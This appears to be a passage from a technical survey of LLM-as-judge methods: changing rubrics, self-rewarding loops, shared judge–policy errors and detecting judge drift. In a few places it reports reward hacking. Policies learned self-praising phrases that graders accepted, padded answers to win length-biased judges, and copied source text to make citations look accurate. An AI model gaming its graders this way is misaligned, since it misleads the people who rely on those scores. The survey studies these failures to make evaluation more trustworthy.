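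Ties also persisted during RACE's training. All eight answers tied in 24.5% of the groups examined, and the rate fell only from 24.2% around step 50 to 22.4% around step 700. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had met all the criteria, but the judge may be partly responsible for the ties. When GPT-5.4 replaced the 1.7B judge in applying RACE's rubrics, the score on RewardBench 2 rose from 49.2% to 65.7%. With the 1.7B judge, using RACE instead of EvoLM added only 3.2 points. A developer who sees many ties might gain more from a better judge than from a better rubric schedule.

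### What ties a changing rubric to an outside standard

RACE uses no human labels or known answers during training. DynamicRubric's outside standard is the Nectar rankings, which GPT-4 produced in 2023 for answers from models of that time. These rankings can help orient the rubrics, but both the labels and the answers are now old. DynamicRubric suggests refreshing the rankings when the system is in use.

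*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, late 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds scoring criteria during training but always keeps the human-written ones in the score. People first write a rubric for each prompt, with about 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for scientific ones. The method then compares eight pairs of answers at each training step. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from either the original model or the previous step's policy. OpenAI's o3-mini turns the differences into new criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.

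Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They treat the true reward as a weighted sum of everything that matters, some of which the rubric leaves out. The error in a training update is then at most:

constant × total weight of the missing criteria

Each missing criterion that o3-mini finds lowers this limit. By the same reasoning, each criterion that people don't care about raises it, but the proof assumes there are no such criteria.

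*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) bases its rubrics on web search and uses them to train an 8B model to write long research reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria for each question from search results, and these stay in use throughout. During training, it adds criteria for both good and bad features, based on the 8B model's reports and the sources that model found. The system drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps a limited number of those whose scores vary most. Search supplies facts that GPT-4.1 might lack, but GPT-4.1 still determines which facts matter. With fixed rubrics, basing the criteria on search results raised the average score from 55.6 to 56.7.

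Known answers provide the strictest check. ARCO, which Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, designed for agents that answer questions in several steps, writes three criteria for each search or final answer. It scores the action from −1 to 1 on each and averages the scores. The step scores must add up to the outcome, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one:

penalty = (sum of step scores − outcome)²

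If two searches score 0.2 each and a correct final answer scores 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.09. This constrains the total, but many combinations of step scores give the same total, and nothing directly checks the text of the criteria. The model could write meaningless criteria that yield convenient scores, so Tian and colleagues add another penalty for moving away from its original wording. In a test of whether the rubrics describe the right action, GPT-4o mini read a rubric and picked the matching action from four options 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

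*SkillRubric* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the rubric itself against outcomes. It accepts a revised rubric only if the revision agrees better than the previous version with a fixed verdict on whether each recorded attempt succeeded. It also rejects a revision that gains agreement by loosening all its criteria. These checks are useful for any task with a reliable final verdict, but letters and essays usually don't have one.

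### Who measured the gains

None of the main comparisons between fixed and changing rubrics used people to grade the final answers. The table shows the gain from changing the rubric in each comparison.

| System | Comparison | Gain (points) | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Human-written rubrics alone | 2.2 on general questions, 2.3 on scientific ones | An LLM applied human-written rubrics |
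| DR Tulu | Initial rubrics alone | Up to 2 | LLMs applied human-written or human-checked rubrics |
| DynamicRubric | Fixed rubrics from a 235B model | 8.6 on AlpacaEval 2 | An LLM compared answers |
| RACE | Rubric updates on a fixed schedule | 1.7 | Tests with known answers |
| ARCO | Fixed criteria | 4.8 on HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B | Exact match with known answers |

The OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu results are the closest to human judgment because people wrote or checked the test criteria, which training couldn't change. Rezaei and colleagues also had people grade two to six answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used those grades to choose the LLM that scored answers during training. Changing the rubric produced a small gain in both systems. DR Tulu's average score rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning, so fixed rubrics would probably have produced most of that improvement.

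Win rates from LLM judges can exaggerate progress. On AlpacaEval, training with human-written rubrics raised the win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the win rate corrected for answer length went from 28.2% to 28.0%. OnlineRubrics raised the uncorrected win rate to 55.0%, but the corrected one only to 30.4%. Rubrics tend to reward answers for including things, which makes answers longer. DynamicRubric's large gain on AlpacaEval may also be partly due to longer answers.

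WeChat Search ran a live test comparing a model trained with DynamicRubric against the previous production model. Total searches, time spent and positive user actions all rose by statistically significant amounts, but Tencent doesn't disclose how large the increases were. The test compared two production models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rubrics during training. More searches could also mean that some people had to search again.

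ARCO's results don't depend on judges' tastes, but each test has only 500 questions. In two other settings, its lead over fixed criteria was 1.4 points, or seven questions. A simple right-or-wrong reward was also hard to beat. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, training with that reward reached 39.4% to 41.0%, compared with 42.8% for ARCO. DR Tulu's method reached 32.2%, lower than the untrained model.

DynamicRubric's test of co-evolution had only two rounds. RACE's phase lengths imply about 20 switches to rubric training in 500 policy updates, but its main tests measure problem-solving, so they wouldn't show whether its standards had moved away from what people want.

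### Criteria that separate answers for the wrong reason

A criterion can separate answers perfectly and still reward a false claim. In discussing the carbon dioxide question, Rezaei and colleagues describe the sentence "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable feature that a fixed rubric would miss. This is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion that rewarded the sentence would restore the training signal as well as the fourth criterion in the earlier table, but it would train the policy to repeat the error.

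Rewarding separation can also lead the generator to drop criteria that still matter. In the limewater example, the four criteria together earn a separation reward of 0.047. The sulphur dioxide criterion alone earns 0.188, so the generator earns more by dropping the other three. The policy could then stop naming limewater without losing points until the generator restored that criterion. DynamicRubric's anchor reward may discourage this, since basic criteria help rank weak answers. OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu prevent it more directly by keeping their initial criteria.

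Keeping every criterion creates a different problem, because the machine-written ones can gain too much influence. OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to the ten or so that people wrote for a general question. With equal weights, the machine-written criteria would account for about 44% of the score. They could affect training even more than that, because they target differences between answers, while the policy may already meet many of the human-written criteria.

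Longer lists of criteria often repeat the same themes. Tian and colleagues tested ARCO with one to nine criteria per step, and accuracy peaked at three. Lists of nine still covered only about three distinct themes, mostly restated in different words. The researchers interpret the repetition as the model giving more weight to important themes. That may be true, but it also means a theme's weight depends on how many ways the model happens to phrase it.

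The policy can also learn wording that appears to meet a criterion without meeting it. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy began to praise its own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and LLM graders accepted these claims. DR Tulu's rubric writer looks for similar tricks, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate, and adds criteria that penalise them.

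DynamicRubric's criteria can reward wrong answers because its generator is instructed to avoid criteria that need outside knowledge to check. In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane. Both scored 15 points under the untrained generator's criteria. Under the trained generator's criteria, the better answer scored 53 and the other 24. The new criteria check whether the answer states its values for mass and radius, mentions wind speed or pressure, and compares its estimate with the options. None checks whether the final answer is right, so a policy could learn to include these details and still choose the wrong option.

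Tricks become harder to remove once they are common. GRPO can penalise a trick only if at least one answer in the group lacks it. If 95% of a policy's answers contain self-praise, a group of eight includes at least one without it about 34% of the time. At 99%, that falls to about 8%. Comparing the current policy with the original model, as one version of OnlineRubrics does, can reveal a trick that all the current answers share. But even a perfect criterion against the trick can't change the policy until the policy writes an answer without it.

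## Judges that learn from their own verdicts

RACE trains one model to write both answers and rubrics, without human labels. Other systems apply the same idea to verdicts in a closed loop, where a judge improves by using its own judgments or those of a closely related model, with little or no new human input.

Closed loops are cheap to run and might also remove a limit on quality. Yuan, Pang and colleagues argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that human ability may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. The risk is that the judge and the policy converge on a standard that people don't share.

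### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only examples in which the scores matched human rankings. They then repeated these steps:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, using fixed instructions.
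4. The researchers pair the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, and train the model on the pairs with DPO.

The table shows the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, and how often its scores ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Agreement with people (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
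| One round on its own verdicts | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| Two rounds on its own verdicts | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

Human examples accounted for most of the judge's improvement. Agreement with people was 65.1% without the grading examples. Adding them raised it by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The test covered only about 190 prompts, so the 3-point gain could be partly noise.

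The policy's improvement is also hard to measure, because its answers more than doubled in length and GPT-4 may have favoured longer ones. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and also preferred the later versions. But scores fell on some tests with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

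*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The model, Llama 3 8B, scores each of its answers 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose scores vary most and have the same model compare the written judgments behind those scores. The model then trains on the best and worst judgments and on the best and worst answers. When several answers have similar scores, the researchers favour the shortest, which kept answers from growing much longer.

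They ran four rounds, twice as many as Yuan and colleagues, and repeated the original method on the same model for comparison. The win rates are again against GPT-4 Turbo, this time corrected for length.

| Round | Self-Rewarding, win rate (%) | Meta-Rewarding, win rate (%) | Self-Rewarding, agreement with people (%) | Meta-Rewarding, agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
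| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

With both methods, the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose in every round, but the judge's agreement with people ended about where it started. The researchers suggest that the judge had adapted to model-written answers, whereas people had written the answers in this test. That would be a case of response shift. The Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement with GPT-4 did rise on answers from the original Llama model, but nobody collected human labels for them.

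The judge also became more lenient. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of this training, the judge's average score for answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though that model hadn't changed. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained only the policy.

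Closed loops can still beat a separate judge. In the first round, Meta-Rewarding reached a 27.9% win rate, compared with 24.6% when a 34B reward model chose the answers. The researchers think the reward model may have favoured long answers.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers. *URPO* (2025) brings self-rewarding into GRPO. For open-ended prompts, the policy writes a group of answers, scores them all in a single reply, and trains directly on those scores, with no separate judge to check them.

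### Learning from self-contradiction

A judge that changes its verdict when two answers swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders, and finding this out takes no labels. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues use this signal in *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025). Their method, Learning While Evaluating, changes the judge's written guidelines but not the model. The selective version works as follows:

1. The judge compares each pair in both orders. If the verdicts match, the verdict is final.
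2. If they differ, the judge uses its guidelines to write instructions for that particular pair, then gives a new verdict.
3. The judge writes feedback on its own verdict. After every four such pairs, it revises the guidelines.

A full version skips the first step and learns from every pair. The researchers tested both versions with GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs of answers to questions about images. The last two columns follow from their reported accuracy and consistency.

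| Method | Right in both orders (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) | Verdict depends on order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 19.9 |
| Selective version | 64.8 | 29.2 | 6.0 |
| Full version | 64.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |

The selective version made GPT-4.1 much more consistent, and most of the newly consistent verdicts were right. But it skipped the 27.2% of pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged wrongly in both orders, errors that Jwa and colleagues acknowledge the method can't identify without labels. Even if it had resolved every contradiction correctly, GPT-4.1 would have been right on only 72.8% of pairs.

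The full version corrected many of these stable errors, which shows that a judge can sometimes find its own mistakes by re-evaluating a case. This improvement did not occur on a second benchmark, where the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 11.6% to 11.9% and accuracy fell slightly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, with the selective version raising its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 47.3% to 70.3%. Its starting score was below the 50% expected from random guessing. The reported figures are consistent only if many of its original replies contained no valid verdict, so part of the gain may come from clearer output.

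In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the judge instead grades the same content in several translations and rewrites its criteria where the verdicts conflict. An error the judge makes in every language would again go unnoticed.

### GrowLoop's human-labelled seed

GrowLoop, a system from Alibaba's Amap, judges whether a chatbot's replies seem human (Lin, Gao and colleagues, *GrowLoop*, 2026). It starts with 50 conversations and four replies to each. The researchers chose conversations in which three experts had agreed on the rating of every reply. LLM agents turn the 200 ratings into a rubric, and Gemini 3.1 Pro applies it. Where Gemini's scores differ from the experts', the agents look for a general flaw in the rubric and revise it.

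Agreement on the quality of replies rose from 65.4% to 86.6% over 10 revisions. Those same replies had guided the revisions, so the more important test used 178 new conversations. The comparison includes only the 51% of replies in these conversations that the experts rated identically. GrowLoop matched the experts' verdicts, including ties, on 78% of pairs, compared with 58% for the next-best method. Without ties, it led by only 87% to 85%, so it was mainly better at recognising when two replies were equally good.

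A small amount of relevant human data helped here. Skywork's reward model, which was trained on general preferences, ranked the replies in nearly the opposite order to the experts on many conversations, and its average correlation with their rankings was −0.20. The researchers explain that it scored detailed replies higher, while the experts often wanted something short and sympathetic.

GrowLoop also writes its own test conversations. It checks each set against an assumed ranking of four models, taken from public benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and a small Qwen model last. It then replaces conversations until the scores reproduce that ranking well enough. If a lower-ranked model sounds more human than a higher-ranked one in some conversations, GrowLoop will tend to replace those conversations.

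The system requests new human labels when it finds a recurring failure that its rubric doesn't fully cover. An LLM identifies these failures, so any it misses won't lead to new labels. Lin and colleagues tested one full cycle but haven't yet shown what happens when new labels are added.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge become stricter as the agents it grades improve. The title refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help, and to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

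The system searches for better AI agents by having a model edit their code. It divides the search into stages:

1. One evaluator grades all the agents and stays the same throughout the stage.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on those examples.
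4. After a replacement, the system deletes the old evaluator's scores, so that it never compares scores from two different judges.

The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. An evaluator that is right on 18 of 20 examples scores about 73%, and one that is right on 85 of 100 scores about 78%. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

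This prevents large declines but not small ones. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score on the labelled set, a replacement can score at most 2η lower than the evaluator it replaces. If estimates are off by up to 3 points, the replacement could score up to 6 points lower.

The fixed labels also limit what the evaluator can learn. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post that the evaluation is tied to what the labels can already measure. If the labellers missed a kind of error, an evaluator that catches it gains nothing on this test and may lose points.

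### The circularity argument

The main objection to closed loops has three premises:

1. The judge and the policy share some errors, because they are the same model or because one learned from the other.
2. The loop can detect an error only through a disagreement, either between the judge and the policy or between two of the judge's own verdicts.
3. A shared error causes no disagreement.

If all three are true, training the judge or the policy on the other's output can't reveal the errors they share. Suppose a judge and a policy each pick the answer they rate as better in 100 pairs, and each is right on 70. The developer then trains the policy to copy the judge. The last column shows what would happen if people settled the disagreements instead and both models learned from those decisions.

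| | Before training | Policy copies judge | People settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| They disagree | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement (%)** | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| **Accuracy of each (%)** | 70 | 70 | 85 |

When the policy copies the judge, agreement rises from 70% to 100% and accuracy doesn't change. Shared errors double from 15 to 30, because the policy also learns the judge's mistakes. Even perfect human labels on the disagreements don't correct the original 15 shared errors.

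A loop can also make a model more confident in an error. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple version in which the reward is the model's own log-probability:

reward(y) = ln P_now(y)

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, so the odds favor the wrong answer 3 to 1. If DPO-style training with a β of 1 fully matches the difference in reward, the odds become 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. The same process helps when the more likely answer is right, so this loop can improve a model that is usually right while making its remaining errors harder to remove.

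The second premise does not always hold. The full version of Learning While Evaluating corrected many verdicts that GPT-4.1 had consistently got wrong. A model may also recognise an error in a finished answer even if it would have made the same error while writing. The argument is most convincing for errors that remain after careful reconsideration.

The Red Queen results include a possible example of a judge and an agent adapting to each other. Three LLM graders scored mathematical proofs from 0 to 7. The system's best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed agent. This apparent lead depended entirely on the grader that evolved in the same system. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so it must have given about 4.9 to the agent from its own system and 4.05 to the other. It may have recognised real progress that the other two graders missed,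 and the standard errors, about 0.4, are larger than the lead.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude that when judges and policies adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference would make shared errors more likely. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the researchers paired answers of equal quality, so that a preference for the judge's own answer would count as bias. More capable models were no less biased, and were sometimes more biased. Scoring several qualities separately reduced the bias by an average of about 31.5%.

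Tech Times explains that judges tend to favour text they would be likely to write themselves. This bias matters even when a model compares only its own answers, because a preference for predictable text would favour its most typical answer in every round. A fixed bonus for its own writing would cancel out, since every answer would receive it.

Other researchers think much of the measured bias comes from the judges' limited ability. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using answers from similarly capable models as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, this correction removed nearly 99% of the average self-preference across 11 models. On MMLU, though, 7 of the 11 still clearly favoured their own answers.

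*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that apparent self-preference disappeared under controlled conditions. In the raw scores, three of ten recent models rated their own answers significantly higher than other models' answers, and two rated theirs significantly lower.

Strict self-preference may therefore be weaker than the early results suggested. But the circularity argument only requires that the judge and the policy share errors, and they share one whenever the judge accepts the policy's wrong answer because it can't solve the problem itself. Using a different model as the judge may not be enough to prevent this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them.

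### Validation that expires

A company might check its judge against people once and then let the loop run. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that such a check covers only systems similar to those in the test. Her examples come from search engines and systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. The problem develops in stages:

1. Researchers test an LLM judge on systems that don't use LLM judges, and it agrees well with people.
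2. Developers build similar judges into their systems, for example to choose which documents to show. People confirm that the results improve.
3. More systems now select whatever an LLM judge prefers, so a high score from a similar judge says less about quality.

Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from one search method, and then finding that this method is perfect. Her paper is an argument with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how quickly a judge's validation goes out of date. The accuracy of the Meta reward models described earlier dropped on the next batch of labels, which suggests that validation can go out of date within weeks, though people's questions were also changing.

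### Ways to break the circle

Developers can train a judge on examples that fooled its predecessor. In the Red Queen experiments on scientific papers, a search that kept its evaluators fixed produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates.

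This works only if the collected papers deserve rejection, but no human reviewers read them. The new reviewer also became very strict. People had accepted half of the test papers, while it accepted 32%. It was right about 80% of all the test papers. These figures imply that it rejected about 38% of the papers that people had accepted.

The new reviewer also changes what counts as progress. Four LLM reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the best co-evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline's. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the co-evolved writer's papers and another 86%. All four preferred the new writer to the baseline, which is some evidence of improvement, but they clearly don't share a standard for a good paper.

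Using judges from several model families reduces shared errors if the families make different mistakes. In the example with 100 pairs, two models that are each wrong on 30 would share about 9 errors instead of 15 if their mistakes were independent. But models often learn from similar data, and Dietz points out that developers can build a panel of judges into their systems as easily as a single judge.

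Judges from different model families can also fail for the same reason. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't shown the constraints the answers had to meet. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with each round. A judge from a second family caused the same problem. Across their experiments, what the judge was shown mattered more than which judge they used.

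Checkable tasks provide evidence that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. In the Red Queen system, an evolving code reviewer helps guide the search, but programs also have to pass tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of new tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search without the reviewer. This is the clearest success for a co-evolving judge, because tests measured the result. Tests can't show whether the judge is right about things they don't cover, such as whether people find the code easy to read.

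New human labels cover matters of taste too. Dietz recommends collecting them on current systems' answers in every development cycle, because developers can't build human judgment into a system as they can an LLM judge. They can train a reward model to imitate people's past choices, but the model can't supply people's reactions to a new kind of answer.

The number of labels matters, especially if a developer also uses them to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revises a judge's instructions after comparing its scores with experts' scores. The paper's test sets have 9 to 100 cases. In a set of 9, one changed verdict moves the agreement rate by about 11 percentage points, so a revision can easily look like an improvement by chance.

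The choice of answers to label also matters. Companies often send annotators the cases on which their models disagree, because those seem most informative. In the example with 100 pairs, this would miss all 15 errors that the judge and the policy share. If people checked 10 pairs chosen at random from the 70 on which the two agree, they would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

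## Comparing scores after the judge has changed

If new human labels show that a judge has become less accurate, a company can update or replace it. The new judge may be more accurate, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this problem by deleting the old evaluator's scores, but a company that tracks quality over several years needs to keep them.

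Suppose a company's old judge gave the 2024 model's answers an average of 7.1 out of 10, and its new judge gives the 2026 model's answers 7.4. The company can have both judges score both sets of answers to find out how much of the 0.3-point rise comes from better answers rather than from the change of judge.

| | 2024 answers | 2026 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| New judge | 6.6 | 7.4 |

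The new judge scores the 2024 answers 0.5 points lower than the old judge did. This is judge drift, a change in how a judge scores the same answers. Measuring a real change in the system being graded requires the same judge to score both the 2024 answers and the newer ones. The improvement is 0.8 points when the new judge scores both sets and 0.4 when the old judge does. Comparing the new judge's scores for the newer answers with the old judge's scores for the 2024 answers gives 0.3, which mixes the improvement with judge drift. The company needs human labels to find out which judge is closer.

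A judge can drift even if the underlying model stays the same. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos, line breaks or synonyms to judges' prompts. On most of the text-quality criteria they tested, these edits changed how closely the scores tracked the text's estimated quality by more than 10%, the most they consider acceptable. In an extreme case from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026), three versions of a ChatGPT-based judge gave the same eight stored answers average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10.

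### Whether a newer judge is a better one

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares two ways of upgrading a judge. One is to use a larger model, from Qwen3 1.7B up to Qwen3 32B. The other is to use the next release, from MiniMax's M2 to M2.7. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen judges matched the labels.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
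| LLMBar | 419 pairs with a misleadingly attractive wrong answer | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| PandaLM | 894 general pairs | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 pairs with human votes | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 single answers graded on three levels | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The researchers compared each model with the next on all three sets of pairs. After they corrected for running 18 tests, only the move from 1.7B to 4B was a reliable improvement, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points from the one before. A real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected with 419 pairs, so the MiniMax upgrades may have helped slightly.

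A new judge can change the ranking of a company's models even if it is as accurate as the old one. Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs can disagree on up to 30% of them.

Stronger judges were less biased, but still somewhat biased. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding meaningless padding affected 55% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'.

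Replacing a judge can also reverse a bias. In Soumik's tests with padded answers, the Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer version, while the Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter one. If a company switches its judge from Gemini to Claude, the model that pads its answers most could fall in the ranking even though it hasn't changed.

The software around the judge can also affect scores. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

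### Shifted scores and changed rankings

Upgrading an LLM judge doesn't consistently make it stricter or more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had LLMs score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models.

| Upgrade | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
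| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Correlation with human scores would not reveal these shifts, because it does not depend on how high or low a judge's scores are overall. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges in the study, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

An upgrade can also change the order of the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* distinguishes three kinds of change, using judges that scored machine learning research proposals:

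- **The scale shifts.** Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A company can correct the average with a formula.
- **The order changes.** Gemma 4 ranked many proposals differently from Gemma 3. No formula based on the old scores can recover the new order, so the company has to score the proposals again.
- **The scores stop distinguishing between answers.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, but its scores were useless for ranking.

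After the judge was upgraded, the set of proposals in its top 30% changed by 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Part of this is noise, since a judge doesn't rank everything identically each time it runs. The changes were 12, 35 and 14 percentage points larger, respectively, than those between repeated runs of the same version.

### How anchors identify a changed judge

A company knows when to check for drift if it planned the upgrade, but a supplier can also change the model behind a judge without telling its customers. If the average score then falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tells these apart with an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with fixed human scores. All scores run from 0 to 1.

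1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor.
2. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new answer.
3. A program calculates the rescaled gap between the judge and the human:

   gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

   A gap of 0.5 means that the two scores match. The average gap from step 1 is the baseline.
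4. The program keeps two running totals of evidence, which both start at 1. After each re-scoring it multiplies them by:

   - for a stricter judge: 1 + bet × (baseline − gap)
   - for a more lenient judge: 1 + bet × (gap − baseline)

The bet controls how fast the evidence can grow, and the program sets it using only earlier re-scorings. An alarm goes off when either total reaches 2R / α, where R is the number of qualities scored, such as helpfulness, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm.

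A separate main monitor looks for falling scores on new answers. To save money, a cheap judge scores every answer and the main judge scores a sample, which the monitor combines using prediction-powered inference. The two alarms together give one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither alarm has sounded.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm sounds first, alone, or within a set number of answers after the main alarm.
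- **System:** the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that window.

Suppose the judge scores one quality, the accepted risk is 5% and the baseline gap is 0.55. The threshold is then 2 × 1 / 0.05 = 40. If the gap falls to 0.50 after an update, each re-scoring with a constant bet of 1 multiplies the evidence for a stricter judge by 1 + (0.55 − 0.50) = 1.05. The evidence passes the threshold after 76 re-scorings, when it reaches 1.05^76, or about 40.8.

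Real scores vary around these values, so the evidence grows more slowly. Suppose the judge alternates between one point below the human score and one point above it on a five-point scale. The average gap is still 0.50, but the evidence takes 87 re-scorings to pass 40. If the judge alternates between two points below and two points above, it takes 177.

The threshold limits false alarms no matter how often the company checks. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages 0.55, so the multiplier averages 1 and neither total tends to grow. The chance that a given total ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40. With two totals, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

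### Tests of the method

Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). Each run had 1,200 items, with any change introduced at item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which made the scores slightly more lenient. In another, the judge model stayed the same but a new prompt told it to be strict. The accepted risk of a false alarm about the judge was 10%.

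| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Version change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt correctly attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms with no change, anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, rolling test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares recent gaps with the baseline after every re-scoring, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The rolling test makes many more checks than that, though they overlap and so aren't independent.

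The 60 of 60 result is limited evidence because all the runs drew on the same stored scores, so they test one version change 60 times. Detection was 97% in a second comparison, apparently because it excludes alarms raised before the change. If so, two of the 60 detections were false alarms that happened to give the right verdict. The method also needed a median of 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings, to detect this small change.

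In half of the 120 stricter-prompt runs, the product got worse at the same time. In those runs, "judge" still counts as the correct verdict, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A company that gets this verdict still has to check its product with a judge it trusts.

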